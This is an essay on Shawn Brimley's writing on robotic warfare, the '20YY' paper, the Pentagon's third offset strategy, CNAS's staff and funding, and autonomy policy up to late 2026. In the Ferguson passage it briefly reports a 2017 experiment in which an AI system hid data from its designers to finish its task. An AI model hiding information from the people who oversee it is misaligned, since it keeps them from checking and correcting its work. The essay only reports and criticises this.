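Later incidents offer some evidence against the first of these fears. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and neither government escalated. The lack of a crew seems to have made restraint easier in both cases. But people were flying those drones by remote control, so the incidents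 are weak evidence of what would happen between machines that choose their own responses.

### Ethics, recommendations and loss of control

In the paper's summary, Work and Brimley promise "profound debates" about the ethics of robotic war. The last two sections, on strategy and on what to do now, cover deterrence, crises, bases, allies, the division of work among the services, and the balance between offense and defense, but not whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill or who would answer for a mistake. The only ethical problem that Work and Brimley discuss directly is whether soldiers might feel pressure to take drugs that sharpen their minds.

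The recommendations are also thin and mostly general, although FitzGerald and Sayler call them "specific". Work and Brimley want the Pentagon to spend more on research, revise its plans for landing troops under fire, develop new concepts and units, and stop protecting old programs. They don't name a program to cancel, a robot to buy or an amount to spend. The conclusion is mainly an appeal to start thinking early, much like the case for long-range planning that Brimley had been making since 2006.

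The two texts also do not discuss AI that fails by itself or escapes human control. The loss of control they describe comes from enemies, who might hack into a network and "usurp control" of the machines on it. Scharre and Brimley joked about a "zombie robot army turned against us". They also asked how to train operators to trust automation to the right degree, which touches on machine error. But neither text considers a system that pursues the wrong goal or resists correction. Brimley was an early writer on AI in war, but these papers do not make him an early writer on AI safety.

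### Was the shift really inevitable?

"20YY" is inconsistent about how certain its forecast is. Near the beginning, Work and Brimley "hypothesize" that the trends they describe "may" cause a revolution in warfare. Twenty pages later they are convinced that it is only a matter of when. They offer very little new evidence in between to justify the stronger claim, and since the revolution could come in any year of the century, it would be hard to prove them wrong.

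In an endnote, Brimley and Work cited the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argued in 2005 that theorists of military revolutions had failed to identify a single truly revolutionary period since 1918. Their paper doesn't answer him. The closest Brimley came to a reply was when he and Scharre wrote that the robotics revolution "will happen" because the technology was commercial and would spread, while American leadership in it was "an open question". That is a good argument that drones would become common, but a weaker one that they would transform war, because an opponent can adapt.

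Mark Safranski, a strategy blogger who liked the paper, pressed this point in *Thoughts on CNAS “Preparing for War in the Robotic Age”*. He warned that an army built around robots would be in terrible trouble if an effective countermeasure appeared in the middle of a war. He thought that rich countries might choose a few sophisticated robots over many cheap ones, to price out their rivals. He also expected dictators to use robots against their own people. Work and Brimley described a similar use, an American demonstration in which ground and air robots dispersed a simulated crowd, but presented it only as a promising way to make up for a shortage of troops in counterinsurgency.

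Michael Ferguson, an Army intelligence officer, made a broader criticism in *The Digital Maginot Line* (2019), which addressed the Pentagon's later third offset strategy and did not mention "20YY". He compared faith in robotic war to France's faith in its border forts before 1940. Drones and missiles can destroy targets, he argued, but wars end in political settlements that usually need people on the ground. He thought leaders who expected a clean and distant war would be more willing to start one. He also worried that AI could give officers bad information faster than they could check it, and cited a 2017 experiment in which an AI system hid data from its designers to complete its task.

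Brimley and Work would have accepted some of this. They had rejected the 1990s idea that technology could lift the fog of war or make war short and clean, and wrote that precision makes the battlefield more lethal. On escalation, they argued that other countries would build these weapons anyway, so the United States had to prepare and help develop norms. Ferguson concedes that Russian and Chinese programs oblige the Pentagon to explore autonomous weapons. Their argument justifies preparation, but it does not show that putting fast autonomous machines into a crisis would be safe, and Ferguson has the stronger argument on that point.

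### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The prediction about large numbers of cheap weapons has held up best. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both sides in Ukraine used huge numbers of small drones, many built from civilian parts, and expected to lose them. The cost problem also appeared. From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea fired missiles costing around $2 million each at Houthi drones that cost a small fraction of that. The hoped-for remedies have come more slowly, and the Navy stopped work on its electromagnetic gun in 2021. In November 2026 the Pentagon was still trying to shorten its approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

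The number of drones has grown faster than their autonomy. During the first years of the war in Ukraine, people steered most of the small attack drones, and electronic jamming was one of the main defenses against them. Jamming gave both armies a strong reason to let drones navigate to targets without a radio link, as Work and Brimley had expected. But the coordinated swarms central to their paper did not decide that war. Infantry, artillery and trenches remained important, which fits Ferguson's view better than theirs.

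American policy has since moved a long way in their direction. In 2023 the Pentagon started a program called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, who had supervised Brimley's work on the 2010 QDR, was in charge of it as deputy secretary. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the program faced immense technical and personnel challenges.

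The pace picked up in 2026:

- In June President Trump told the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported.
- Around the start of July Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*.
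- Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after that, an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) found that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

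## What did he build at CNAS, and how far did his ideas reach the Pentagon?

Brimley returned to CNAS in late 2012 as director of studies, the post James Miller had held when the institute opened. A director of studies is responsible for the quality of everything a research institute publishes. He helps researchers choose projects, edits their drafts and steps in when something goes wrong, which leaves little time for his own writing. Jerry Hendrix, a Navy captain who joined in 2014 to direct the defense program, joked more than once that they should swap jobs so that Brimley could write more.

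Ilan Goldenberg, who directed the Middle East program, writes in the CNAS volume of tributes that Brimley hired people he trusted and let them get on with their work, while the wrong person in the job would micromanage everyone and drive good people away. By Flournoy's account, the research staff grew under Brimley from a handful of scholars to 40 full-time employees, with 10 interns, five visiting fellows and about 40 adjuncts. Output rose from eight substantial reports in 2007 to more than 40 in 2017. That comparison starts in the institute's first year, when it had a staff of seven, so it includes five years when other people ran the research.

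The new staff expanded CNAS's work well beyond defense planning. Phillip Carter set up a veterans program in 2013, Ben FitzGerald started one on technology, and Elizabeth Rosenberg started one on energy, economics and security. Loren DeJonge Schulman, Julianne Smith and Kate Kidder began research on women in national security. CNAS also added programs on Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Paul Scharre, whom Brimley also brought in, was directing the technology program by 2018.

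Several of Brimley's recruits later held senior posts in the Biden administration. Smith became ambassador to NATO, Rosenberg an assistant secretary of the Treasury, and Susanna Blume head of the Pentagon office that checks what military programs cost. Brimley was good at choosing people a later administration would want, but he was not responsible for their success, since all three had worked in government before joining CNAS.

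### Money from the defense industry

CNAS took in about $8.8 million in the year ending September 2015 and spent about $7.2 million. Its donors have included Northrop Grumman, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, several oil companies, Taiwan's representative office in Washington and the US government. Flournoy writes that researchers chose their own subjects and did not follow funders' wishes. She also says that Brimley became a skilled fundraiser while he was responsible for the quality of the research.

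Senator Jim Webb had already asked Kurt Campbell, the institute's co-founder, about possible conflicts of interest when Campbell appeared before Congress. Campbell answered that CNAS had "kept a very clear line" and that none of its publications touched on its corporate donors' work.

That answer would have been hard to repeat by 2014, because Northrop Grumman had built the X-47B, an experimental drone that took off from an aircraft carrier in 2013, and Work and Brimley were calling for many more unmanned aircraft. But CNAS also published work that must have displeased parts of the industry. Brimley invited Hendrix, then still in the Navy, to write a paper questioning whether supercarriers had a future, and Brimley and Scharre proposed cutting the Air Force's short-range fighters.

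The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, later reported that CNAS had repeatedly broken its own ethics policy without acknowledging it. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates embassy paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that restricts exports of missiles and large drones. CNAS then drew on that study for a public paper about American drone exports. There is no evidence that a donor changed any of Brimley's conclusions, but readers had good reason to want to know who funded CNAS's work.

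### The third offset strategy

Work left CNAS after about a year and became deputy secretary of defense on May 1, 2014. His main project at the Pentagon was the third offset strategy. In Pentagon language, to "offset" an enemy's strength is to cancel it with better technology and new ways of fighting instead of matching it tank for tank. The standard history begins in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its key allies, and President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. Once the Soviets had a comparable nuclear arsenal, the Pentagon turned in the 1970s to guided weapons and stealth aircraft that could destroy Soviet reinforcements far behind the front.

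In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (2021), Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues point out that officials numbered these episodes afterward, and that no Soviet invasion ever tested either one. They think Work's circle valued the story because it helped persuade people.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel called for a third offset in a speech that September and launched the effort on November 15, 2014, as the Defense Innovation Initiative. He had warned that the United States could no longer take for granted its dominance at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017).

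In 2014, the strategy was meant to counter the anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) threat from Chinese and Russian guided weapons. Newsday explained it as an answer to being badly outnumbered by China or Russia, which better describes the Cold War problem.

Work and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, divided the effort into five parts. They wanted the government to treat China and Russia as competitors, the services to develop new ways of fighting, and the Pentagon to find new technology, run more war games and decide which weapons to reveal as a deterrent and which to hide. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) lists five technical priorities that Work later named: machines that learn, machines that help people make decisions, equipment that assists people in the field, teams of people and robots, and networked weapons with some autonomy.

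### What Brimley told Congress

Brimley gave his own version to a House subcommittee on December 2, 2014, in a statement titled *The Third Offset Strategy* (Brimley, 2014). He warned the Pentagon against choosing technologies first and looking for a strategy afterward. Officials should begin with the military problem, which he put as a question: how would American forces deter and defeat an opponent whose guided weapons were as good as theirs? His recommendations followed from it:

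- find a way to stop missile salvos without spending far more than the attacker, probably with lasers and other directed-energy weapons;
- make sure aircraft carriers can strike from beyond the range of enemy missiles;
- keep American battle networks working under attack, and seek superiority in cyberspace;
- make full use of unmanned and increasingly autonomous systems, and invest in the power storage they need to stay in the air or underwater for long periods;
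- bring commercial inventions into the military quickly;
- share more advanced weapons with allies;
- study how new weapons would affect the risk of war in a crisis.

The advice on allies departed from the Cold War model. The offset of the 1970s had depended partly on export controls that kept American technology from the Soviet Union. Brimley thought advanced technology was now spreading so widely that the United States should loosen its export rules for friendly countries. Others working on the third offset worried more about leaks. One official told Gentile and colleagues that pulling ahead was nearly impossible "if the Chinese were in the car with us". The United States could in principle share technology with allies and still guard against leaks, but China might steal a weapon's design from any country that receives it, so the risk grows with each one added.

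"20YY" had already argued that robot technology would be available to everyone, so Brimley thought any American lead would have to come from adopting it faster and using it better. Sadler, a Navy captain who supported the strategy, similarly warned that a purely technical advantage would be temporary, because Russia and China were also investing in autonomous weapons.

Brimley described a "use or lose" problem in crises. Long-range guided weapons are hard to defend against, so each side may fear losing its missiles and networks to a surprise attack and feel pressure to fire first. He expected the problem to worsen as more Asian countries bought such weapons. He asked planners to study the danger but did not suggest how to reduce it.

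### Did the strategy start at CNAS?

According to Newsday, the strategy "originated with a CNAS study that Brimley co-wrote", evidently "20YY". The name, at least, came from elsewhere. *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018) quotes William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research in the late 1970s, using the phrase "offset strategy" in 1997. Work credits Paul Kaminski, who played a leading part in developing stealth technology under Perry. Kaminski described the two earlier offsets in a talk that went online on January 22, 2014, the same month CNAS published "20YY". Work watched it, discussed it with him, and took from it both the term and the basic idea of a third offset.

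Much of the substance was also older. The "20XX" war games of the 1990s had pitted American forces against a large opponent modeled on a rising China and made heavy use of unmanned vehicles. Robert Work spent most of the following decade at CSBA, which had helped run the games, and co-wrote studies in 2007 and 2008 arguing for drones on aircraft carriers. Inside the Pentagon, Ashton Carter had set up a Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012 to find quick ways to counter new Chinese weapons.

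Newsday's claim still has some support. Gentile and colleagues think the closing section of "20YY" in many ways summarizes the third offset, and FitzGerald and Kelley Sayler say the paper gave Work the intellectual framework for what he did in office. Work and Brimley also put autonomous systems at the center of the paper in January 2014. Gentile and colleagues credit a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, with convincing Work that autonomy would be a key component of the offset, but Sadler dates that study to 2015, after the paper came out.

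"20YY" is best described as an early public statement of ideas that Work had been collecting for years and then took into government. To say that the paper originated those ideas is too strong, and Brimley's own contribution was smaller than the paper's. Gentile and colleagues focus on Work and introduce Brimley as his co-author. Their history relies heavily on interviews with Work and his former colleagues, and a Pentagon history office sponsored it, so it may undervalue people outside the Pentagon. Yet even Flournoy, in an admiring tribute, says only that Brimley helped to conceive the strategy.

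### What became of it

The third offset never had much money by Pentagon standards. The 2017 budget proposal included $3.6 billion for it, about 0.6 percent of the defense budget, and $18 billion over five years, according to Sadler. Of the $18 billion, $3 billion was for teams of people and machines, the part closest to "20YY". That is $600 million a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of defense spending. The armed services also resisted the third offset because they feared that paying for new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

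The best-known project to come out of it was Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017 to sort drone footage with artificial intelligence for operations against the Islamic State. Google took part until its employees revolted because they did not want to work on war. Brimley had told Congress that the Pentagon must learn to import commercial technology, and Maven showed that the Pentagon also had to persuade the people who made that technology.

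The effort lost momentum after the 2016 election. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, agreed with much of it but saw it as a way to acquire new capabilities, not as a strategy. Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, reportedly chaired the main steering panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018. Hasik (2018) argued in *Beyond the Third Offset* that the project had remained largely a technology strategy, despite what officials said. He doubted that autonomy and artificial intelligence would obviously offset anything, or that the United States would keep a lasting advantage in them.

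Gentile and colleagues judge the third offset a success in changing how the Pentagon thought, though they agree that in its short life it did not produce weapons that canceled out Chinese or Russian strengths. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, not terrorism, as the country's main security concern and listed artificial intelligence and autonomy as important technologies. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon strategy official at the time, told them that the document could not have existed without the third offset. They admit that nobody can prove a direct link, and other officials had been moving in the same direction before Work arrived. Work's effort also had support outside the administration. *While We Can* (2015), a CNAS report, backed it and could cite a bipartisan panel that had raised the alarm about American military superiority in 2014.

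### Arguments outside the Pentagon

In "Renewing America's Strategic Solvency" (February 2013), Brimley and Jacob Stokes argued that the United States should limit its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to fighting terrorists and training local forces, and put more effort into the economy, education and research that its power rested on. They opposed both open-ended wars and a general withdrawal from the world.

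Stokes says in the CNAS volume that it took courage to write this, though he names other authors with similar views. The position was also close to that of Obama, whose staff Brimley had just left. Obama's administration had made rebuilding the domestic foundations of American power part of its strategy from its first year.

"Ctrl + Alt + Del", which Brimley wrote with Scharre for Foreign Policy in 2014, was much bolder. The magazine had asked what the American military would look like if somebody designed it from scratch. Brimley and Scharre questioned why the country had two armies and four air forces, and proposed abolishing the services. They organized the forces around three missions: defending the homeland, defeating adversaries and keeping a stabilizing presence abroad. Brimley thought the four-star commanders in charge of each region had too much influence over foreign policy, so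 in peacetime a two-star officer would coordinate each region's military activities and the forces there would report to the State Department's chief of mission.

Senior mentors who saw the draft advised them not to publish. Scharre remembers receiving more hate mail than at any time before or since, along with enthusiastic praise and an invitation to speak at the Pentagon. Many readers took the article for a set of proposals, although it was repeatedly labeled a thought experiment. Some asked what would happen to each service's history and loyalty, and Scharre answered that a blank sheet has no history. His answer is consistent with the exercise but doesn't address whether soldiers fight as well for a new organization. The United States has since moved in the opposite direction, creating a separate Space Force in 2019.

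In November 2015, Brimley and Schulman began "Agenda SecDef," a series of essays on the website War on the Rocks with practical advice for the next defense secretary. They mainly argued that good policies are useless to a secretary who does not know how to get the Pentagon to act, because meetings, memos and travel will soon fill the secretary's time. They published nine essays before the 2016 election. Both also worked on private plans for a new secretary, and Brimley expected to return to the Pentagon.

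Trump's victory ended that prospect. On December 6, Brimley testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee at a hearing on emerging defense challenges and worldwide threats. He and Schulman then revived their series for Mattis. Schulman admits that few people read the new essays, but says she and Brimley heard through Pentagon gossip that the right officials had them and found them very annoying.

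His last report, "Building the Future Force", dealt with the difficult problem of destroying truck-mounted missile launchers, which can fire and drive away before anyone shoots back. In 1991 American aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without one confirmed kill. The report divided the task into finding a launcher, tracking it and hitting it before it moves. Brimley and Hendrix assigned one stage each to three young research associates, Alex Velez-Green, Adam Routh and Lauren Fish, and Brimley wrote the conclusion. He was optimistic that America's innovative culture and free markets would outweigh its handicaps, including tight budgets and regulations that discouraged inventive companies from working with the Pentagon.

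Success would create its own danger because China, Russia and North Korea also put nuclear missiles on mobile launchers. A country that expects to lose those missiles has the same reason to fire early that Brimley had described to Congress.

Hendrix's draft introduction praised "20YY" as a model of forecasting. Brimley cut the passage, telling him, "I can either be an author on this paper, or one of its subjects." Hendrix put a milder version back, expecting to argue about it later.

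### WestExec and the fellowship

By the summer of 2017 Brimley had decided to leave CNAS around the end of the year. He became a founding partner of WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that Flournoy started with Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, and other former officials. According to Dignity Memorial, he held a share of the business. He had almost no time to work there before he died of colon cancer on January 9, 2018, at 40, leaving his wife and three children. Two days before his death, Hendrix had reminded him that their report was still waiting to be published.

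CNAS has run a fellowship for young national security professionals since 2009. It has been called the Shawn Brimley Next Generation National Security Leaders Fellowship since 2018. Four people who were fellows before the name change have served in the House of Representatives: Mike Gallagher, Maggie Goodlander, Pat Ryan and Riley Moore.
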